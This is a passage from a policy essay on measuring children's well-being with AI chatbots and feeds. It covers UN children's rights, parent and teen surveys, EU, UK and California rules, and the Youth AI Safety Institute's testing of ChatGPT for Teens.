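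These rights conflict when a parent asks to read a child's chats. Under Article 18, parents have the primary responsibility for bringing up their child, and reading the chats might reveal a threat. But the committee warns that monitoring can stop a child from contacting a helpline, and that some parents are themselves the danger. The rights to information and protection also conflict, because Article 17 calls for both access to diverse material and guidelines to protect children from harmful material.

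A child's best interests are meant to guide such decisions, but the Convention gives no formula for ranking the child's rights, and a well-being score can't provide one either. Suppose a company finds that reading children's private messages raises their average life satisfaction by 0.1 points. That gain alone would not justify reading the messages, because privacy is a separate right, not one component of an average.

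In the general comment, the committee wants governments to ensure that automated systems "are not used to affect or influence children's behaviour or emotions". Read literally, this seems to prohibit optimising for well-being altogether, and would even rule out a chatbot that encourages a child to finish her homework. But the passage is about freedom of thought and practices that manipulate it, so the committee more plausibly means influence that bypasses a child's own judgement. Even then, secretly steering a child towards a higher well-being score looks hard to defend.

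But the committee does have a view of what a good childhood contains. It says digital devices should not replace in-person contact among children or between children and their parents. That counts against the lonely girl's chatbot, even if she prefers it to drama club.

Companies already settle such conflicts. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, announced in August 2026, notifies parents about dangerous chats. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that no alert arrived when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings. Testing can show whether the alerts work, but not which subjects should trigger them. Adding a subject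 to those that trigger alerts reduces privacy for every teenager who wants to discuss it.

### What children and parents want

UNICEF asked more than 300 children about well-being in the first round of research for its digital-play framework. They mentioned physical health, safety, mental stability and positive emotions, but above all they described well-being as loving others and being loved by family and friends. They also valued digital play as an escape that let them calm down before they faced other people again, though an expert might score the same behaviour as avoidance.

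The children wanted companies to consult them. As one British child said of designing games, "they are the ones that are going to play the games". The children also saw drawbacks in digital play, including isolation and boredom. The workshops were about play, so they are weaker evidence of what children want from a chatbot they confide in.

Parents and teenagers disagree most about personal conversations. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents. Of the teenagers, 12 per cent had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice and 16 per cent for casual conversation. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that about six in ten of these parents were comfortable with their teenager using AI for help with schoolwork,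 fewer than a third with casual conversation, and only 18 per cent with emotional support, the only use a majority rejected.

If teenagers were equally likely to seek support from a chatbot whatever their parents thought of it, more than 6 per cent of all American teenagers would have done so against their parents' wishes. Many of those parents wouldn't know, since 64 per cent of teenagers in the survey used chatbots but only 51 per cent of parents thought their teenager did. About four in ten parents had never discussed chatbots with their teenager.

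Parents don't agree with each other either. Three in ten parents in lower-income households were comfortable with emotional support from a chatbot, a higher share than in richer households. The survey doesn't explain the difference, but families that can't afford a counsellor may see the chatbot differently from those that can. A rule based on the average parent's view would go against the views of many of these families.

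In other areas, parents and teenagers are closer than the public debate suggests. ConnectSafely's *Parents and Teens Don't See Eye-to-Eye about AI* cites a Common Sense Media study in which 70 per cent of parents and 62 per cent of teenagers worried that AI may reduce creativity. Large majorities of both groups were also concerned about data privacy. However, most teenagers saw AI as a helpful tool for learning, while many parents associated it with cheating.

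People who share that concern may still disagree about whom to keep out. A mother may object to a company storing her son's messages and still want to read them herself. The mostly American parents in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) wanted chatbots to reflect their own desires as well as their children's needs, which points in this direction. By contrast, adolescents told the UN committee that they especially wanted confidential mental and sexual health services online. Some children also wanted more support from their parents, particularly when they found them punitive or too restrictive.

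### The case against optimising childhood

A critic can accept that a company's well-being score is accurate and still reject it as a goal. Mill thought that a person's way of life is best for him because it is his own, even if it isn't the best in itself. He was writing about adults, but adolescents learn to choose their own way of life by making decisions and living with the results. If a chatbot quietly guides a girl to the choice with the highest expected score, it takes the decision away from her and she loses the practice, even when the choice is right.

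Parents can also make bad decisions for their children, but they know the particular child, live with her and hear her objections, while a company knows which advice worked for the average user. Different families make different mistakes, so other people can compare the results and learn from them. But if a company's score undervalues solitude, its product pushes every shy child who uses it to socialise more.

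Minority ways of life are especially vulnerable because the harm may never appear in the score. Suppose a feed finds that videos in a country's main language please children slightly more, and shows fewer in the language of a small community. As a result, the share of the community's children who speak its language falls by 3 per cent of its previous level with each new year group. After 20 years, the share will be

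0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

or 54 per cent of what it was. Every year group may have reported high life satisfaction, and no single update did anything that a trial would detect. Yet the preamble to the Convention stresses the importance of each people's traditions and cultural values for children's development.

Experts can build one way of life into a measure without intending to. Raghavan and Alexandrova warn against indicators that presume certain ways of raising children are normal. One UNICEF indicator measures whether mothers are still breastfeeding their two-year-olds, which assumes that the mother is available, can produce milk and lives in a community where this is customary. A scoring rule that rewards an AI product for supporting a user's own choices carries the same risk.

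This is a strong argument against letting a company choose the goal, but it doesn't settle who should choose instead. Parents and children may want different things, though critics often speak of "families" as if they didn't. A boy in a strict religious community may be glad of a feed that shows him other ways to live, and he doesn't owe it to his parents to keep the community alive. Article 14 of the Convention protects both his freedom of thought and religion and his parents' right to guide him.

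### What supporters can reply

Supporters can point out that a feed has to put some video first. Thaler and Sunstein similarly argue that any way of arranging choices makes some options more likely to be chosen. A feed that maximises watch time may drive out a minority language even faster. Strictly, this isn't paternalism, because the company does it for its own benefit rather than the child's, but it is hardly more respectful of the child.

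Engagement isn't a neutral goal, but that doesn't mean experts should choose the goal instead. A company could also let a family pick between feeds, or let a teenager set her own aims. Replacing engagement with well-being also carries a risk, because parents who are suspicious of an app obviously designed to hold their daughter's attention may relax when the same company promises to look after her well-being.

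Protecting a child from serious harm differs from shaping her life. A rule that a companion app must not help adults make sexual advances to children is compatible with a childhood spent practising the violin, joining drama clubs or living in a strict religious community. A target that rewards every increase in a child's sociability score favours some of these lives over others. Minimum protections also need less philosophical agreement, since people who disagree about the value of solitude can agree that a chatbot shouldn't encourage self-harm.

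It isn't always clear what counts as a minimum. "Has at least one friend" sounds like one, but it could justify a great deal of pressure on a boy who is happy alone. For older teenagers, a useful limit is soft paternalism, which means interfering only to make sure that a person is acting voluntarily and knows the relevant facts. A chatbot could tell a 16-year-old that she has talked to it for three hours and that it is software, and then let her carry on. That would be too little for a 9-year-old, or for a 16-year-old in immediate danger.

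Children can also help define the measure, as they did in UNICEF's workshops. This answers part of the objection, because a measure children helped write is less likely to omit what matters to them. But the 300 children in the workshops can't consent on behalf of millions of others, and a panel of children can outvote a minority just as adults can. Researchers also decide which of the children's suggestions become dimensions and how much each one counts.

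A company could judge a product partly by goals that each child sets. If a boy wants to speak up more in class this term, the company can ask him in December whether he does. This would respect his goals better than an expert score would, but it would make products hard to compare, because a chatbot would look better if its users set easy goals. Some children would also set harmful goals, such as eating as little as possible, so the minimum protections would still have to apply.

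### A question about sexuality

Suppose a 15-year-old boy asks a chatbot whether he might be gay. His parents believe same-sex relationships are wrong and have told the company they don't want the chatbot to discuss sexuality with him.

The chatbot could follow his parents' instructions by refusing and telling him to ask them. They can cite their right under the Convention to guide him, including in matters of religion. But he also has a right to seek information, and he is much more able to use it than he was at 8. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child wants children to have confidential access to trustworthy health information, and notes that children valued finding information online about sexuality. Governments can restrict the right to information by law where necessary, for instance to protect public morals, so the legal answer may differ between countries.

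Alerting his parents would be worse than refusing, because it would reveal something he may not have decided to tell anyone, and he couldn't take it back. The committee says that privacy may be vital when parents threaten a child's safety, and a chatbot can't tell from one question how his parents would react.

The company could make the opposite mistake by training the chatbot to tell him that he is gay and should come out to his family. That would steer him as much as telling him it is a phase, and he could lose his home. The company would also be ignoring Skelton's point that adolescents need to try out identities, which includes being unsure for a while.

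The most defensible reply gives the 15-year-old accurate information, tells him that he doesn't have to decide now, and explains how to reach a trained person in confidence. The committee wants to exempt online counselling services for children from any parental consent requirement, but it also wants them to have trained staff and oversight, so a general chatbot shouldn't use the exemption to become his counsellor. Even someone who values sexual innocence in childhood has less reason to object here, because a boy who asks this question has already begun to think about it.

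His parents can still tell him what they believe, but they can no longer stop him from hearing other views, and parents who would have responded kindly miss a chance to help. The company can reduce the damage to their trust by telling them and their son, before he starts using the chatbot, which subjects it will discuss and which will trigger an alert. If he mentions that his boyfriend is 33, protecting him becomes more important than keeping the conversation private.

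A well-being score would be a poor guide to this conversation. Suppose his life satisfaction falls from 7 to 6 for some months while he thinks about the answer, but would have stayed at 7 if the chatbot had changed the subject. A company that optimised for monthly satisfaction would teach the chatbot to change the subject. The company would do better to test the reply for accuracy, privacy and pressure in either direction. Religious and secular reviewers could rate the same replies for pressure. Where they disagree, the company would have to choose a rule and publish it, so that parents and teenagers can see whose judgement it followed.

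## Who requires or carries out such evaluations today?

The main laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom and California require companies to assess certain risks to children, but none requires them to measure their young users' well-being. IEEE 7010, a voluntary standard from the engineers' association IEEE, calls for developers to measure well-being. The Youth AI Safety Institute, an independent tester in the United States, examines how products behave.

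### Three laws about risk

The three laws are the European Union's Digital Services Act (2022), the UK's Online Safety Act (2023) and California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243 (2025). The European Commission, the EU's executive, has added *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025), which cover the privacy, safety and security of minors on online platforms.

| Rules | Status | What companies have to assess or report |
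|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act (EU) | In force | Very large platforms and search engines assess systemic risks every year, and before they release functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks |
| Guidelines on minors (EU) | In use since 2025 | Platforms open to minors should review the risks every year, rate them and publish the outcome |
| Online Safety Act (UK) | In force, with the first children's risk assessments due in July 2025 | Services that children are likely to use assess the risk of harm from their content and design |
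| SB 243 (California) | In force since January 2026, with yearly reports from July 2027 | Operators of companion chatbots report how often they referred users to crisis services |

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires companies to assess risks that include "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being" and to consider how their recommender systems contribute to them. It covers only harm to well-being, so a platform would have nothing to report if its feed made teenagers a little happier. If a feed lowered well-being by 0.05 standard deviations, the platform could argue that no single person had suffered a serious consequence, even if the drop affected millions of children.

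The Act also lets the companies choose their evidence, without specifying a scale, a sample size or a comparison group, which limits what regulators can learn. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online* reports that the first EU overview of these risks covers mental health and minors, and draws on the platforms' own risk assessments, audits and transparency reports. Regulators can learn little from such an overview about how children are doing if the platforms haven't asked the children.

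The guidelines on minors leave more room for a well-being measure. Under them, a platform's review should consider the platform's positive impact on children's well-being as well as the risks, and include metrics for tracking over time whether its safeguards work. A company could use KIDSCREEN for this, or count how many minors have private accounts. It should also involve children in the review and repeat it after a significant change, such as adding generative AI. If a feature seems risky, the company should take precautions until there is evidence that its effects aren't harmful.

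The European Commission calls the guidelines a "significant and meaningful benchmark" for judging platforms, but they aren't themselves a law, and following them doesn't guarantee compliance. They exempt most companies with fewer than 50 employees and a turnover of up to €10 million, which could include the maker of a small companion app. They also define a platform as a service that spreads its users' information to the public, so a chatbot that talks to one child in private seems to fall outside them unless it is part of a larger service, like Snapchat. The Commission planned to evaluate the guidelines in 2026, according to its reply to the European Parliament (European Commission, 2026).

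The European Commission has proposed a stricter law. Its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, covers risky AI systems as well as social media, and would restrict children under 15 from opening accounts by themselves on certain platforms. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* (2026) reports that technology companies would have to prove their services are safe by design, and that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. According to MLex (2026), an expert report for the Commission had recommended in July that companies bear the burden of proof. If the proposal becomes law, its effect will depend on what regulators accept as proof. A company could offer a list of safety features, a behavioural benchmark or a randomised trial, but only the trial would measure the product's effect on children.

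### Who gets to see the data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act may do more to help measure well-being than the risk assessments do. It lets researchers request internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, after a national regulator has checked their independence, funding and data security. The detailed rules, which took effect in October 2025, give examples of data researchers can request, including records of what individual users saw and the results of companies' tests of new features.

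Those test results could be especially valuable, because a platform that has randomly given half its teenagers a new feed has already done the difficult part of a trial. But if the company measured only clicks, it can't supply well-being scores. Researchers would have to survey the same teenagers, which requires their consent and a way to contact them, and Article 40 doesn't oblige the company to run a survey for the researchers.

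### The UK and California

The Online Safety Act defines harm as physical or psychological harm. A service that children are likely to use must consider how many children of different ages use it, how likely they are to encounter harmful content such as posts that encourage self-harm, and how its algorithms and business model affect the risk. It must also assess any significant change to its design before making it, but it can do so without showing how the change affects children.

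Ofcom, the UK regulator, tells services to start from evidence such as user complaints and data they already hold. Larger or riskier services may also need evidence such as product tests, outside research and consultation with users. A well-being survey would be useful evidence but isn't compulsory. As passed in 2023, the Online Safety Act covered search services and services where users can encounter each other's content, so some chatbots fell outside it.

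California's law comes closest to requiring companies to measure a state of mind. Operators of companion chatbots must have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". But suicidal thinking is only one part of well-being, and operators see it only when a user expresses it in a chat. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and suggest taking a break.

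The main figure in the yearly reports, the number of referrals to crisis services, is hard to interpret because it can rise even when the chatbot misses a larger share of cases. Suppose 1,000 conversations warrant a referral in the first year and the chatbot makes 740 of those referrals. The next year, 1,500 conversations warrant a referral and it makes 1,080. The reported number rises by 46 per cent, but the share of missed cases also rises, from 26 to 28 per cent, and many more people are in distress. To tell whether an increase reflects better protection or more distress, California would need to know how many conversations warranted a referral, for example from an outside check of a random sample.

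Other American states are legislating quickly. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission (JCOTS), counts 16 states with chatbot laws by the end of July 2026. It finds that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing, and that there is little evidence so far on whether particular design features cause emotional harm across the population. JCOTS still recommends legislation, partly because mandatory transparency would help produce that evidence. It thinks states waited too long for information about social media.

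### UNICEF's guidance and IEEE 7010

In December 2025, UNICEF published the third version of its *Guidance on AI and children* for governments and companies. The seventh of its ten requirements is to support children's best interests, development and well-being. This goes further than avoiding harm, and UNICEF names improving child well-being as one of the opportunities AI offers. The new version also pays more attention to AI companions and comes with a checklist.

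IEEE 7010, published in 2020, is more specific about how to measure improvements in well-being. A team begins by listing the people its system could affect, whether or not they use it, and the effects it might have. The standard gives 12 domains to consider, including life satisfaction, feelings, psychological well-being, health, education and community. The team then picks indicators for the relevant domains, preferably from established surveys and statistics, and combines people's own reports with objective data. It puts the indicators on a dashboard, collects data before and after release, and uses the results to improve the system.

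The developers of a homework chatbot, for example, might choose unaided maths scores for education, KIDSCREEN for psychological well-being and time spent with friends for community. A dashboard reports these separately, so a gain in maths can't mask a drop in time with friends. But the team chooses its own indicators and could leave out friendship if it expected a poor result. Scores from before and after release also can't isolate the chatbot's effect without a comparison group. Some of the domains, such as work and government, suit adults better than 9-year-olds.

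UNICEF recruited governments and businesses to pilot an earlier version of its guidance, and published case studies of how each would implement it. The 2020 draft had recommended making improved well-being a primary success criterion, but the pilots don't show that anyone did so. A plan to apply the guidance's ten broad requirements can improve a product without producing a single well-being score. Evidence that chatbot companies have used IEEE 7010 is harder to find, though some may have done so privately, since nobody has to report using a voluntary standard.

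### The Youth AI Safety Institute

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families, launched the Youth AI Safety Institute in May 2026. Common Sense Media (2026) compares its work to crash-testing cars, where independent ratings inform buyers and push manufacturers to improve. The institute started with an annual budget of $20 million, according to a CNN story on KRDO.

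The Youth AI Safety Institute's *We're crash-testing AI* lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest, philanthropists and family foundations among its funders. The institute says it alone controls its research and results, and it bars funders' current employees from its advisory board. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* notes that Common Sense Media had rated Anthropic's Claude a moderate risk and ChatGPT-5 a high risk, which suggests that funding doesn't guarantee lenient ratings. Dependence on funders can still influence which products an organisation tests and when. Common Sense Media also campaigns for children's safety, and alarming results attract more attention than reassuring ones.

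The institute's staff open accounts registered to a particular age and talk with the product while playing a range of teenagers, from curious to vulnerable. They often repeat a prompt because chatbots' replies vary. Experts in fields such as child development and mental health help design the tests and judge the replies. The company can correct facts before publication but can't edit the findings.

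The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains how the institute rates products on eight principles, including keeping children safe, working effectively, supporting human connection and using data responsibly. The institute also tests for "Red Line" harms, such as facilitating suicide, sexual exploitation or disordered eating. A chatbot must currently recognise at least 95 per cent of clear crisis disclosures.

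Each harm gets a risk level based on its severity and likelihood. A "severe" harm is rated an unacceptable risk even if it is infrequent, while a "considerable" harm is rated high risk at most, even if the testers expect it to happen. Severe harms that happen often enough determine the overall rating, however good the rest of the product is. But a small, widespread effect, such as slightly fewer friendships among millions of teenagers, would probably have little influence on the rating.

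Common Sense Media's page *Youth AI Safety Institute* says that the only benchmark that matters "is your kid's well-being". The institute's product ratings don't measure well-being. They show that a chatbot failed to offer a hotline, but not how many children needed one or whether those who saw one felt better. The institute plans separate research on how AI affects young people's well-being.

Robbie Torney, who leads the institute's assessments, acknowledges these limits in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter*. He writes that a researcher with a test account "still isn't a teen living their life alongside the product", and asks who checks the standards and how testers know that what they call harmful matches what harms a child. A full assessment can take weeks, and the product may have changed by the time the results appear. The institute is working on these problems with Harvard's Berkman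 Klein Center. Fowler (2026) reports in *Our first priorities* that the institute has begun to draft standards for the most severe harms and to automate some tests. Automated tests would be faster, but developers could also tune their products to pass them.

### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and features that it turns on for users it knows or believes to be 13 to 17. The institute had tested ChatGPT with teenage accounts in July and early August, so it repeated the prompts after the launch and compared the results. It used more than 4,000 prompts in all. On 7 October, the institute rated the product an unacceptable risk and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe.

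ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and generally didn't give instructions for suicide or self-harm. But the Youth AI Safety Institute found that after the launch ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals testers thought necessary, and fell short of the 95 per cent threshold on three of five Red Line harms. Teenagers could also leave Study mode, which is meant to guide them through homework, by choosing "Show me the answer".

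Chance can explain why a chatbot narrowly misses such a threshold, but not why it misses by a wide margin. A chatbot that truly recognises 95 per cent of crises will score below 95 per cent in 38 per cent of tests with 100 disclosures. Even in tests with only 20 disclosures, it would miss more than a quarter of the crises only about once in 3,000 tests. The missed referrals therefore show a real gap between what the testers expected and what ChatGPT did, though another group of clinicians might have expected fewer referrals.

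*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI rejected the findings, saying its own larger-scale data showed hotline information appearing more often for under-18s during the test period. This is consistent with the institute's findings, because a chatbot can display hotlines more often and still miss a quarter of crises, as in the California example. OpenAI could settle the point by letting outsiders examine a random sample of anonymized conversations.

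The dispute over parental alerts is harder to resolve. The institute's testers received no alerts from new accounts linked to a parent, but did receive some from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. OpenAI replied that linking two accounts can take several hours and that much of the testing happened before linking was complete. Both explanations fit these results. To distinguish them, testers could link an account, use it only for homework for a week, and then mention suicide. An alert would support OpenAI's explanation over the institute's. Even if OpenAI is right, parents need to know that alerts may not work for the first few hours.

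The institute also found that accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even when testers repeatedly said they were 13. OpenAI says it deliberately waits for several signals and that its age prediction can take up to two weeks. A test lasting more than two weeks could check whether the accounts eventually switch.

The disagreement over homework is about values. The institute counted it as a failure that teenagers could leave Study mode during hours set by their parents. Fried reports that OpenAI allowed this on purpose, after consulting teenagers and education experts. More testing can't show how much control a parent should have over a 16-year-old's homework, but a trial could show whether a stricter lock helps teenagers learn or whether they just take their questions to another chatbot.

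### What each could measure now

Companies, regulators and independent bodies have different strengths.

| | Companies | Regulators | Independent bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | Logs, account lists and their own experiments | Whatever the law lets them demand | Test accounts, volunteers and, in the EU, data requests |
| Incentives | Growth, and fear of lawsuits and bad publicity | Public duty, under political pressure | Public benefit, but they need funders and attention |
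| Expertise | Software and experiments | Law and auditing | Often child development and mental health |
| What they could measure now | Effects of a new feature on users | Trends in well-being across many products | Product behaviour, and well-being in volunteer panels |

Companies are best placed to find what causes changes in children's well-being, because they can add a well-being scale to the randomised tests they already run. But they have little reason to publish a bad result, and lawyers can use evidence of harm from a company's own data against it. A law that requires companies to publish well-being results also needs to require them to measure well-being, because otherwise their safest course would be not to measure it.

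Regulators can't easily run trials, but they could give every large platform the same questionnaire and the same rules for choosing whom to survey. They could also compare the results with national surveys, which include children who don't use the products. Such a survey would work for monitoring, but it wouldn't show that a platform caused low scores.

Independent bodies are well placed to judge a product's behaviour before release if companies give them early access. With funding, they can also follow families who volunteer. In November 2026, OpenAI pledged $2 million to an international research network for tools that measure AI's risks and opportunities for children. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* says that the researchers will control their conclusions and that the findings will be published even if they are negative. The sum is modest for this kind of work.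 It would provide about $110 per child for a single trial with about 18,000 children, roughly the number needed to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations.

Estonia has introduced ChatGPT in schools nationwide, and OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* says the company is working with Stanford and Estonian researchers to study the impact. This study could combine the government's access to pupils, OpenAI's logs and the researchers' choice of outcomes. If it includes a well-being scale as well as marks, and can compare pupils who got access at different times, the researchers could learn how the children are doing as well as how the chatbot behaves.
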